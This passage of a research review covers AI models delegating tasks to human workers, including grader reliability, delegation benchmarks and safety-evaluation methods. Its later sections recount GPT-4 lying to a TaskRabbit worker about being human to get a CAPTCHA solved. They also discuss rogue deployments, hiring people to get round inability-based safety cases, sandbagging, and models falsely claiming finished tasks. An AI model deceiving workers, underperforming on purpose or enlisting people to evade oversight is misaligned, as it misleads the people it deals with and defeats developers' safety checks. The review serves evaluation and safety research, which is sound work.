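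Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed any of the five tests. On the seven platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not clearly different from that of the in-person group. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Some of those failures will have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss workers who write most of their own answers and use a chatbot for the rest.

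One AI agent escaped detection. Its designer knew all five tests and had practised on them, but tried to beat only four. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run for each survey, which paid $1. For now, the tests achieve what Kittur and colleagues recommended, since cheating costs more than honest work. That may change as AI models become cheaper, and the tests deter cheating less when the work pays more. At the same running cost, faking an $8 task would leave a profit of $1.77.

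Asking about AI use catches some cases. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends a direct question because it takes little effort and worked surprisingly well, although the browser-based AI agents in its tests did not consistently identify themselves. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers whom high-precision signs had identified as AI users admitted it.

### How well language models grade human work

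An AI delegator will probably do much of its checking with a language model. Education researchers have tested such models as graders of human work, with mixed results.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 2,377 student essays. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, 11 of the models were harsher on average than the human markers, the harshest by 189 points. The other model gave 30 points more than the humans. All 12 ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, so a model's correlation doesn't show how many essays it would fail.

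At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human markers but failed with one cheap model. Adjusting the model's scores using 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the humans had failed. Averaging repeated marks made the scores more consistent but not much more accurate. A new version of one model marked 133 points lower than the previous one. If a provider updated an AI delegator's model halfway through the survey, the delegator might start rejecting photographs it would have accepted the day before.

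None of those 12 models is among the strongest today, and other work shows that AI graders can match people. In Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, the best AI grader's marks on a university computing exam had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61. But adding a short preamble that asked for a strict grader raised the error of 14 of 17 open-weight models to at least 8 points. The leading closed models also changed their marks, but by less. An evaluator should therefore test an AI delegator with the instructions it will have in actual use, including any remark from the user about being tough on workers.

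An AI grader can also find a real fault and give it too much weight. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a language model grading mathematical proofs often identified real mistakes but penalised them more than the teaching assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. An AI delegator with the same habit would reject a photograph for being slightly blurred even if it showed the doorway clearly.

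Leniency is more likely when the grader doesn't have the right answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the marking guide for a set of exam questions. Without the detailed criteria, AI graders did about as well as before. When Lin removed the official answer too, a measure of agreement between graders fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. AI models wrote the exam answers, so answers written by people might give different results. Still, a delegator checking shop visits has no official answer either, so a good score at grading exams with an answer key may not carry over to that task.

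General quality scores can also miss particular faults. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that an AI model had written. Only one, the use of simulated data, substantially lowered the AI graders' scores. This was a single project, but the result is a reason for a delegator to ask about each possible fault separately, such as whether the photograph shows the right shop, instead of asking how good the report is.

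Conversation can make a grader more lenient. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned students in a chat and then graded them. When a second AI model regraded 40 of the transcripts, the two gave the same grade only 35% of the time. The examiner gave the top grade too freely, apparently because it credited students for answers that its own detailed follow-up questions had drawn out. An AI delegator could make the same mistake by asking a worker "So the entrance was level, with no sill?" and treating "yes" as confirmation.

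A worker might also talk the delegator out of a correct refusal. The evidence for this is indirect. *FIGS* (2026) reports that in a replay of an earlier test of whether chatbots give in to users, a chatbot gave up a correct answer after a rebuttal in at least 37 of 400 exchanges. In others it replaced a wrong answer with a right one, which the earlier test had also counted as a failure. The difference matters for appeals because some workers who protest are right. Evaluators could give a delegator appeals from honest workers it had wrongly refused and from people who had invented their visits, and count how many refusals it reversed in each group. A good delegator would reverse most of the wrongful refusals and few of the correct ones.

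### Why shirking and honest error need different remedies

The pattern of bad answers often indicates their cause. Shirking tends to be concentrated among a few workers. In the first experiment by Kittur and colleagues, eight people produced 73% of the suspect responses, and in the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues examined, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. A bad instruction instead leads different workers to make the same mistake on the same kind of task. If nine workers get the same kind of doorway wrong, the delegator should rewrite the rule about sills rather than refuse to pay them.

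The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes survey responses that looked automated but came from people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. Bot-detection software would not address that problem, but a short English test before hiring might.

It is hard to tell from a worker's overall accuracy why they make mistakes. Suppose Dev visits every shop but counts sills as steps. He answers "step" at 95% of the shops that have one and at 60% of those that don't. Ella stays at home and answers "no step" 90% of the time, whether or not the shop has one. If 40% of shops have a step, Dev is right 62% of the time and Ella 58%, so their scores on a few gold questions would barely distinguish them.

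The delegator can use the error rates from the Dawid-Skene method to decide which answers to keep. When Dev answers "no step", he is right 92% of the time, so the delegator can keep those answers, recheck his photographs of the other doorways and send him a clearer rule. Ella's answers are unrelated to the truth, so someone needs to revisit all her shops. But the error rates cannot prove that she stayed at home, because a visitor who completely misunderstood the question could produce the same pattern. Before refusing to pay her, the delegator should ask for something that only a visitor would have, such as a photograph of the notice on the door.

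## Controlled tests of AI models as delegators

A model may fail to get a job done through someone else because its instructions were poor, because it couldn't solve the problem at all, or because the other party performed badly. Controlled tests try to rule out the last two causes. Most use a second language model as the other party, which is cheap but makes it uncertain how far the results apply to people.

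### Guiding someone who holds the phone

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can help a customer fix a phone problem, such as mobile data that has stopped working. The agent runs the support desk and has 13 tools for reading and changing account records. A second language model plays the customer and has 30 tools for a mock phone. Only the customer can use the phone, so the agent has to ask the customer to check the status bar, for example, or turn off airplane mode. The agent passes only if the phone works at the end.

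To get tasks with known solutions, the researchers wrote small faults, each with code to create it, fix it and check the fix, and combined them in 2,285 ways. They used 114 of these combinations, with two to nine faults each, and compared three conditions:

- *Default.* The customer operates the phone, and the AI agent gives directions.
- *No user.* The AI agent receives a written summary of the problem and operates both the account and the phone.
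- *Oracle plan.* The AI agent receives the correct list of actions and only has to get them carried out. (This is a form of oracle substitution, which a later section covers.)

In the default condition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and its o4-mini solved 42%. With no user, they scored 18 and 25 percentage points higher, or about 52% and 67%. Having to work through a user therefore reduced each model's success rate by more than a third.

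Poor directions may not explain the whole loss. The written summary in the no-user condition also stated what would count as success, so an AI agent working alone had less to find out. The simulated customer made mistakes too. Reviewers read 50 of the telecom conversations and found three in which the customer had made the task impossible. If that rate held across all the telecom conversations, the customer's mistakes could account for up to 6 of the 18 points GPT-4.1 lost.

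Models also did better with a simulated customer described as a patient office administrator than with one described as a retired librarian who was easily flustered by technical terms. When the customer had no description, the models did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Leaving out a simulated worker's character doesn't produce an average worker, so evaluators should describe the workers they want to simulate.

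Current models have almost closed the gap between solving tasks alone and working through a customer. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%. Even if that model could solve every task alone, working through the customer would lower its score by less than one point. The top three scores are within 0.3 points of each other, so the test no longer distinguishes between the best models.

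AI agents solve fewer tasks by voice than by text. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026 by the company behind the telecom test, added live phone calls. Text models solved about 85% of the tasks with reasoning and 54% without it. Voice models solved 31% to 51% in clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Many calls failed after the AI agent misheard a name or an email address. The accompanying paper, *τ-Voice*, attributes 79% to 90% of the failures to the AI agent's behaviour. Those voice models are now nine months old. Evaluators should still test an AI delegator in the medium it will use, because one that briefs workers well in writing may do badly by phone.

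The telecom test measures only part of delegation. The customer wants the phone to work, so they have no reason to shirk. The AI agent also doesn't choose the worker, pay them or combine results from several people. Barres and colleagues add that their test doesn't explicitly model the knowledge gap between an expert and a novice.

### Colleagues who know something the AI agent needs

In *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an AI agent works at a simulated software firm with its own websites, files and chat system. Some of the 175 tasks require information that only a colleague has, and the agent has to work out whom to ask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities.

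In the paper's 2025 revision, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, at 30.3%. Google has long since replaced that model, so the score is now mainly of historical interest. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the same imaginary firm to test how AI agents handle a large set of tools rather than how they deal with colleagues.

The individual failures are still useful for designing tests. One AI agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom to introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another agent could not find the right person on the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. The equivalent in the shop survey would be filing a photograph of one shop under another shop's name. The report would look complete, so evaluators need the delegator's full record of actions to catch this.

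Most models scored poorly on tasks that used the chat system, which Xu, Song and colleagues took as a sign of weak communication skills. This is plausible, but the tasks may also have been harder in other ways. Evaluators could test this with a no-user condition, in which they put the colleague's information in the task description and see how much the score improves.

Neither test asks a model to manage a team. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) proposed a test in which a manager assigns work to a pool of AI and simulated human workers. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) points out that this manager starts with a map of the tasks and their dependencies and only has to edit it, so the test reveals less about how well the manager can break work into tasks. *ClawArena-Team* has the manager create its own team of AI workers. It gives every manager workers with the same abilities, so that differences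 in score reflect management alone.

### AI managers with real participants

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the leader of a job, calling on a person when it needed one. GPT-4o had a profile of each participant listing their abilities, the information they held and the decisions that required their approval. Half of the 32 participants planned trips and half outlined stories. Each did one job led by GPT-4o and a similar one that they led themselves, using the AI system as a tool. The order of the two was balanced across participants. Sessions took about an hour and a half, and participants were paid about $21.

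When GPT-4o led, the travel plans met 86.7% of the requirements, compared with 72.7% when the participant led. Independent raters preferred the AI-led stories in 61% of comparisons and the participant-led stories in 37%. Participants reported less mental effort on the stories when GPT-4o led, but the reduction on the travel plans was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that a language model can lead a short job with a willing person. It is weaker evidence about delegation to strangers, because the participants were partly acting as clients. For example, GPT-4o asked them which trip they would prefer, and their answer can't be wrong in the way a report about a doorway can. The experiment also did not test GPT-4o working alone, so the travel plans may have been better more because of its planning than because of its use of people.

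Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied pay and evaluation in an experiment, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft as workers and gave each three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner (no bonus), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

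| Manager | Rated beginner | Rated intermediate | Rated advanced | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI system using rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI system using a decision tree | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based system paid about 40% less than the human managers because it almost never gave the top rating. Its workers still considered their treatment about as fair as the human managers' workers did, and the researchers detected no loss of motivation. Fairness ratings and motivation both fell under the decision-tree system, which paid even less.

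Neither AI system was a language model, and neither wrote instructions or talked to the workers. The study also had no independent measure of skill, so the human managers may have been too generous. The result still suggests that workers may accept an AI system's harsh decisions at the checking stage without complaining. Evaluators should therefore measure false rejections directly rather than infer them from complaints.

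*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) asked people and language models to assign tasks with different stakes to human or AI workers. The assignments were hypothetical, so the study measures whom a manager would choose, not whether the work gets done. A later section covers Andon Labs' comparison of models, which took place in the field.

Together, these experiments support the view that models can direct cooperative people, but they provide little evidence about how models deal with workers who cut corners. None of them had a language model brief strangers, check their work, decide whether to pay them and assemble the results.

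### Testing delegation with freelance jobs

Evaluators could test delegation on realistic work by adapting parts of two existing collections of freelance jobs, which researchers built to test whether AI agents can do the work themselves. UpBench contains 322 Upwork jobs. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, describes LaborMarketplaceBenchmark, which covers 572 types of task with average payments between $35 and $250 a job. Each task type has a deliverable that the client accepted.

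The checking stage needs the least adaptation. On UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs at its first attempt, and experts marked every submission against detailed criteria. This provides about 128 good deliverables and 194 bad ones with known faults. Evaluators could give an AI delegator the job posts and submissions without the experts' marks, then measure how often it detects bad work and how often it rejects good work. However, the faults would come from AI models, and work by a human freelancer who shirks may show different signs.

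UpBench also provides a baseline for judging feedback. After an expert explained what was wrong, the three AI models that Yi and colleagues tested completed between 18% and 23% of the jobs they had first failed. Evaluators could have an AI delegator write the feedback instead and see whether the models then complete as many of those jobs.

Testing how well a model writes instructions would require people to do new work. The evaluators could reduce each job post to a short goal and have the delegator write its own post from it. They could then hire some freelancers to work from the delegator's post and others to work from the client's original, which serves as a human baseline. The same experts could grade both sets of deliverables, but only on criteria that follow from the goal. One UpBench client wanted "6 advantages and 3 disadvantages, <42 characters each", which no delegator could guess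 from a short goal. Running 100 jobs both ways at LaborMarketplaceBenchmark's prices would cost between $7,000 and $50,000.

Both datasets probably make clients look like better delegators than they are, because they include only completed jobs and so leave out any post so confusing that nobody finished the work. UpBench also can't show where a client's later messages made up for a bad post. It focuses on simple, well-defined jobs with a single payment, so it is of little use for testing decomposition.

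### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the customer-service benchmark τ-bench with real people. They compared 451 participants playing airline and retail customers in 165 tasks with 31 language models playing the same parts. The AI agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks with people and on as many as 77.8% with simulated customers.

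Simulated customers made the job easier. They tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and rarely push back when the AI agent made a mistake. Among messages from people, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. The gap of up to 14 points is nearly as large as the 18 points GPT-4.1 lost in the telecom test when it had to work through a customer. The tasks were different, but a simulation could plausibly hide much of the difficulty a delegation test is supposed to measure.

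Better models aren't reliably better at simulating customers, and simple prompting may not help either. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had behaved. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The error in simulated results varies, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting 14 points from every result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulations overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Replacing one simulating model with another changed the success rate by up to 9 points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, which is a serious problem if the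 workers an AI agent hires come from many countries.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the AI agent, to catch simulators that leak information, invent facts or stop early. This would help evaluators discard faulty runs. But it measures whether the simulator follows its brief, which it can do perfectly without behaving like a person.

Some evidence also supports using simulated workers. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had human leaders solve problems with AI followers and with human teams. Leaders who did well with AI followers also tended to improve the human teams' results. Tests with simulated workers may therefore rank delegators correctly even when the success rates they produce are wrong. However, the leaders in that experiment were people. An AI delegator might do unusually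 well with simulated workers because the two models use language in similar ways, and the test would then rank it too high.

### Simulated workers, confederates or real workers

Evaluators can also use *confederates*, an option between simulation and ordinary hiring in which they pay people to play workers and follow a script. In the shop survey, confederates could make 240 real visits and invent the other 60 reports, which the evaluators would choose at random.

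| | Simulated workers | Confederates | Real workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cents per task | Wages and training | Wages and independent checks |
| Realism | No real visits or temptation | Real visits, scripted shirking | Real visits, mistakes and temptation |
| Repeatability | High while the model stays the same | Fairly high, with a known rate of shirking | Low, because the pool changes |
| Ethics | No workers to protect | Full disclosure and guaranteed pay are possible | Needs consent, fair pay and a remedy for false rejections |

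Tests with people cost far more than simulations. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a delegator whose workers succeed 70% of the time from one whose workers succeed 80% of the time, evaluators need about 290 independent visits for each, or 580 in total. At $8 a visit, that comes to $4,640. Barres and colleagues paid 5.9 cents per task to simulate a customer, so 580 simulated conversations would cost about $34. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found a smaller gap for desk work. People charged an average of $24.79 a task, while AI agents cost between $0.94 and $2.39.

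Simulated workers are a poor way to study shirking because they don't respond to pay. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that offering language models money had no detectable effect on their performance, and neither did telling them to act as human participants. A simulated worker therefore won't become more honest when the fee rises from $8 to $12 unless the evaluators program it to, in which case the test only reproduces their assumption about how pay affects honesty.

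Confederates are better suited to testing the checking stage. They take real photographs and make honest misreadings, but the evaluators know which reports are faked. The evaluators can also explain the whole plan to them and pay them a flat fee, so nobody is harmed when the delegator wrongly rejects a report. But confederates gain nothing from a convincing fake, so they may put less effort into it than a worker trying to keep $8. They also follow the script whatever the delegator threatens, so these tests can measure how much shirking the delegator catches but not how much it deters.

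Testing whether a delegator's checks make people more honest requires real workers, and the task should be one that a chatbot cannot do. *Artificial Effort* calculates that, at typical rates for online experiments, a worker can have a language model do the task for a small fraction of the fee. A test that uses desk work may therefore measure an AI model instead of the worker's own effort.

Hiring real workers also creates obligations. Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, researchers should pay workers at least the minimum wage in the researchers' country, according to the checklist in *AgentForesight* (2026). The Minecraft study had participants' informed consent and an ethics committee's approval. Before *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) placed an AI agent in real teams, every team member signed an opt-in agreement.

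Consent is harder to reconcile with a study of shirking, because workers who know its purpose will probably behave better. Telling them that an AI system sets the tasks should distort the results less, because this changed performance little in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment. With an ethics committee's approval, evaluators could disclose the AI system at the start and the interest in shirking afterwards. They should also pay anyone whose honest work the delegator rejected. Promising this in advance will make the delegator seem better at keeping people honest than it would be without the promise, because honest workers will no longer have to fear a false rejection.

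Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For the repeat, evaluators could randomly assign each delegator to several groups of workers in turn, as Weidmann and colleagues did with leaders of human teams. If a delegator's surveys go well with five randomly assigned groups, its score is unlikely to be the result of getting one unusually good group.

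## Laboratory safety evaluations that involve human helpers

The best-known case of an AI agent hiring a stranger comes from a safety test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions of the model to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources on its own. OpenAI's system card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), briefly describes one run in which the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model lied, and the worker supplied the solution.

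### What happened on TaskRabbit

A fuller account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, reproduces most of the transcript and shows how much the researchers did. They told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Its task was to hire a person to open that account. The researchers supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands and described each page to it in text.

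The model wrote the job post, offered $20 and picked a worker from the site's list. The worker asked whose email address to use, although the post had said that the model would supply one. A few minutes after getting the details, the worker opened the account. The model sensibly checked the work by trying to log in, but got another CAPTCHA. It planned to hand this one to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced that step with a sentence pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model then sent the worker a screenshot.

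The worker solved the CAPTCHA, but the website then presented another. The worker asked, "Are you an robot that you couldn't solve?" and added that they just wanted to make it clear. The model wrote, in reasoning the worker could not see, that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment. The worker solved the new CAPTCHA. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before it submitted the solution, which had expired by then. The researcher ended the run rather than trouble the worker again.

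*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retelling of the episode, acknowledges the heavy human scaffolding but still concludes that the episode proved the model could manipulate people. The lie is the best evidence for this, because nobody told the model to claim a disability. But it was one lie to one worker who had already been helping for an hour, so it is weak evidence of how often such a lie would work.

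The episode shows even less about delegation. The researchers broke the task down for the model twice, first by telling it to hire someone and then by correcting its plan. The model wrote the instruction itself, but the job took only a few minutes. It checked the account, then praised and tipped the worker before finding out whether the last answer worked. ARC Evals scored none of this and had no human delegator for comparison. The researchers were exploring abilities just beyond those of the models of the time, so they were willing to help with obstacles that seemed trivial. That approach is reasonable for exploratory work, but it can't produce a delegation score.

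### How later tests treat human help

Later evaluations still tested autonomy but mostly did without human helpers. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four AI agents on 12 tasks, again with replication in mind. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports similar tests of a later OpenAI model. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) breaks replication down into 20 separate evaluations. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need.

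| Evaluation | Could the model hire anyone? | Did it? | What the evaluators scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, TaskRabbit run | Yes, and the prompt told it to | Yes, one worker | Nothing |
| Kinniment and colleagues | In principle, on at least one task | No | Completion of each task |
| *GPT-4o System Card* | The listed tasks involve no hiring | No hire reported | Success in 100 trials |
| UK AI Security Institute, RepliBench | No, it dealt with simulated people | No | Success on component tasks |
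| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | No | No | Length of task completed half the time |

In the 2023 tests, only one task, counting the dogs in a picture, gave AI agents an obvious reason to seek human help. The designers expected an agent to succeed by finding image-recognition software or by delegating the job to people. All four agents failed, and none tried to hire anyone. One decided to train its own image-recognition model and invented a dataset to train it on. If an agent had contacted a real person, an overseer would generally have intercepted the message, and in some tasks would have acted as that person.

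Three of the AI agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested could hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves, and they did so often but badly. Their messages often left out essentials such as account credentials, apparently because the sender did not realise that the copy lacked them. In one run, an AI agent asked a copy to research a named person but did not mention the person's university, and the copy researched somebody else with the same name. A stranger hired for the shop survey would have had the same trouble with those instructions. The models are long obsolete, but the mistake is still worth testing for.

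GPT-4o succeeded in none of its 100 trials on the replication tasks. If the trials were independent, its true success rate was below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The listed tasks were all computer work, such as loading a language model on a cloud server, so this limit applies only to a model working alone.

RepliBench comes closest to the question of paid help. Its tasks run in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. Models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but every model failed an identity check like those that banks use. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to the traditional financial system "without human enablers". This qualification matters because a person can remove obstacles such as identity checks. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model could find and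 direct someone to do so.

Scores on RepliBench have risen quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and two models exceeded 60% on those evaluations by summer 2025. Those models are now more than a year old. In June 2026 the institute announced RealityTest, which turns one part of the TaskRabbit episode into a benchmark by asking AI systems in five languages whether they are human. It measures honesty about identity, which is separate from the ability to brief a worker well.

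In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR acknowledges that none of its time-horizon tasks involves interacting with other autonomous agents, although real tasks often do. It expects that coordinating with them would make tasks harder, which is a reason to think the tests overstate what an AI agent could do in the world. For a safety argument, the omission can also mean that the tests understate it, since another party may be able to do what the model can't.

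A test that allowed hiring would need a rule for scoring work that the AI agent paid someone else to do. METR has faced a similar problem with cheating. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers its test unreliable at the longer figure. Evaluators should report programming and delegation results separately, because an agent that pays a programmer to finish its task has failed a test of programming but passed one of delegation.

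METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to these models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR judged that the models plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The executive summary does not mention paid helpers or a hiring score, but the definition doesn't rule out paid helpers, since a worker could help to keep such a deployment running without knowing that it existed.

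### The inability argument

Developers have used results like these in inability arguments. Such an argument, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines it, has to hold even if nobody tries to stop the system. Put as premises and a conclusion, the standard version in *Safety Cases* runs roughly as follows:

1. A red team has listed the strategies by which users or the model could cause an unacceptable outcome if the model had no restrictions.
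2. The red team is about as good at finding such strategies as the users and the model are.
3. A model that cannot do the red team's proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies.
4. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (extra training) on them.
5. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
6. The model will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.
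7. Therefore, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic deployment.

Paid help threatens the third premise, because a model that cannot do a step itself can still get it done if somebody will do it for $30. The first two premises may also fail, because a red team that never considers hiring will leave strategies that involve it off its list.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formalizes the problem by proving that two AI agents, neither able to reach a forbidden goal alone, can reach it together when some step requires capabilities from both. The example is deliberately small, with three capabilities and one such step, but it shows that testing each party separately cannot guarantee the safety of the pair. However, the proof assumes that the capabilities combine, and combining them is the hard part when an AI agent hires a stranger. The strength of the third premise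 therefore depends on how well the AI agent handles the four stages, which the solo tests don't measure.

### Replies in defence of the argument

The TaskRabbit run supports the reply that people are slow and costly. About an hour passed between the worker's greeting and the last answer, and the CAPTCHA expired in the meantime. The worker billed an hour for a few minutes of attention, about $29 in total, so the $250 card would have paid for eight such jobs. This is a good reply for steps with short deadlines or plans that need thousands of steps. But most work that people do for each other can wait an hour, and an AI agent can hire many people at once.

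Recruitment has also become easier since 2023. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that attackers who needed physical help used to recruit through slow channels such as personal contacts, and that a marketplace with a programming interface removes much of that delay. Easier recruitment doesn't help an AI agent write a clearer brief, however. Krook still describes how AI agents hire people as under-researched.

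Workers may refuse, and hiring them leaves records. On TaskRabbit, the worker became suspicious, and the site held a job post, a chat, a payment and a review. These are obstacles for an agent, and a later section examines how often workers and platforms notice suspicious requests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* separates inability, where the system is not capable of causing harm, from control, where other measures stop a capable system from causing it. Refusals by workers and checks of records by platforms are forms of control. A developer who relies on them concedes that the model might succeed without them, and needs evidence about workers and platforms instead of more tests of the model.

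The remaining reply is that a model that delegates poorly gains little from the people it hires. This is the only reply that concerns the model's own abilities, so only it can defend an inability argument. The failures of 2023, when models could not brief even their own copies, supported it. It looks much weaker for current models, which direct a simulated customer through phone repairs almost without error. Developers would have to measure whether these models can direct strangers equally well.

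### What score would support or undermine it

The most direct test is to run every proxy task twice, once with the model alone and once with the model given money and a pool of workers. Evaluators can use a harmless task with the same structure as the dangerous one. The workers should be competent and willing, to give the model its best chance, and free to use common sense as ordinary workers do. A model that fails with their help would probably also fail with less cooperative workers, so failure supports the developer's safety case. If the model succeeds, the developer can no longer base that case only on the model's failure when working without helpers, though the result doesn't show that the model could manage workers who shirk or refuse.

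The acceptable score depends on how many attempts the model could make. No successes in 20 assisted trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of 14%, and no successes in 100 with a rate of 3%. Even a 3% rate is not very reassuring if a failed attempt has few consequences, because it gives a 78% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. A hundred trials at TaskRabbit's $29 would cost $2,900 if each needed only one hire, so price is not a good reason to stop at 20.

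An instruction score alone could mislead in either direction. Suppose a model must delegate all five steps of a project, and workers complete each step correctly 70% of the time. Without checks, all five steps succeed in 17% of projects. If the model catches 90% of the failures and has each of those steps redone once, each step succeeds 89% of the time and the whole project 56% of the time. How well the model checks the work therefore determines whether the same instructions weakly support the argument or badly undermine it.

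*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which rest on tests of the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which show that the model lacks a skill the action requires. An indirect argument based on a low score at one stage is risky here because the AI agent may be able to delegate that stage too. For example, an agent that can't judge a photograph might pay a second worker to judge it. A low score for the whole assisted job is therefore better evidence of inability than a low score for any one stage. If a model does the assisted job about as well as the skilled human delegator described earlier, its failures when working alone are very weak evidence of inability.

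### Why a failed test may mislead

The argument's fifth premise concerns *elicitation*, the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance. A model can fail because evaluators did too little of this work. ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that fine-tuning might change the results. Performance also depends on the software around a model. In late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best such software raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40%.

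In a delegation test, a model can also score low for reasons unrelated to its ability to delegate. Evaluators may not have told it that it could hire people, the budget may not cover a trial task, or its browser may not work on the hiring site. Any of these could explain the dog-counting failures, which don't show how the AI agents would have briefed a person. Before treating a low score as inability, evaluators should give the model a working hiring tool and examples of good briefs, allow several attempts, and try fine-tuning it on past job posts and their outcomes.

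Outside reviewers have found that companies do not always justify the methods they use to elicit a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% on whether its methods matched the effort that attackers might make, and the company's own framework acknowledged that others might try much harder. The review does not show how any company treats paid human help. An autonomy score in a system card is evidence about delegation only if the card states whether the model could hire people, whether it did, and who was credited with the work.

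The model may also hold back. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, would be worse because the test would look normal. Models can sandbag when researchers tell them to, but the UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging unprompted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists the lack of proof against sandbagging among the gaps in DeepMind's case. The reviewers also objected that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the safety claim was about the absence of dangerous capabilities.

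*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further and finds a strong case for removing the inability branch from the safety case it examines. One objection it leaves open is that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. This possibility counts heavily against inability arguments because they depend on the model having tried.

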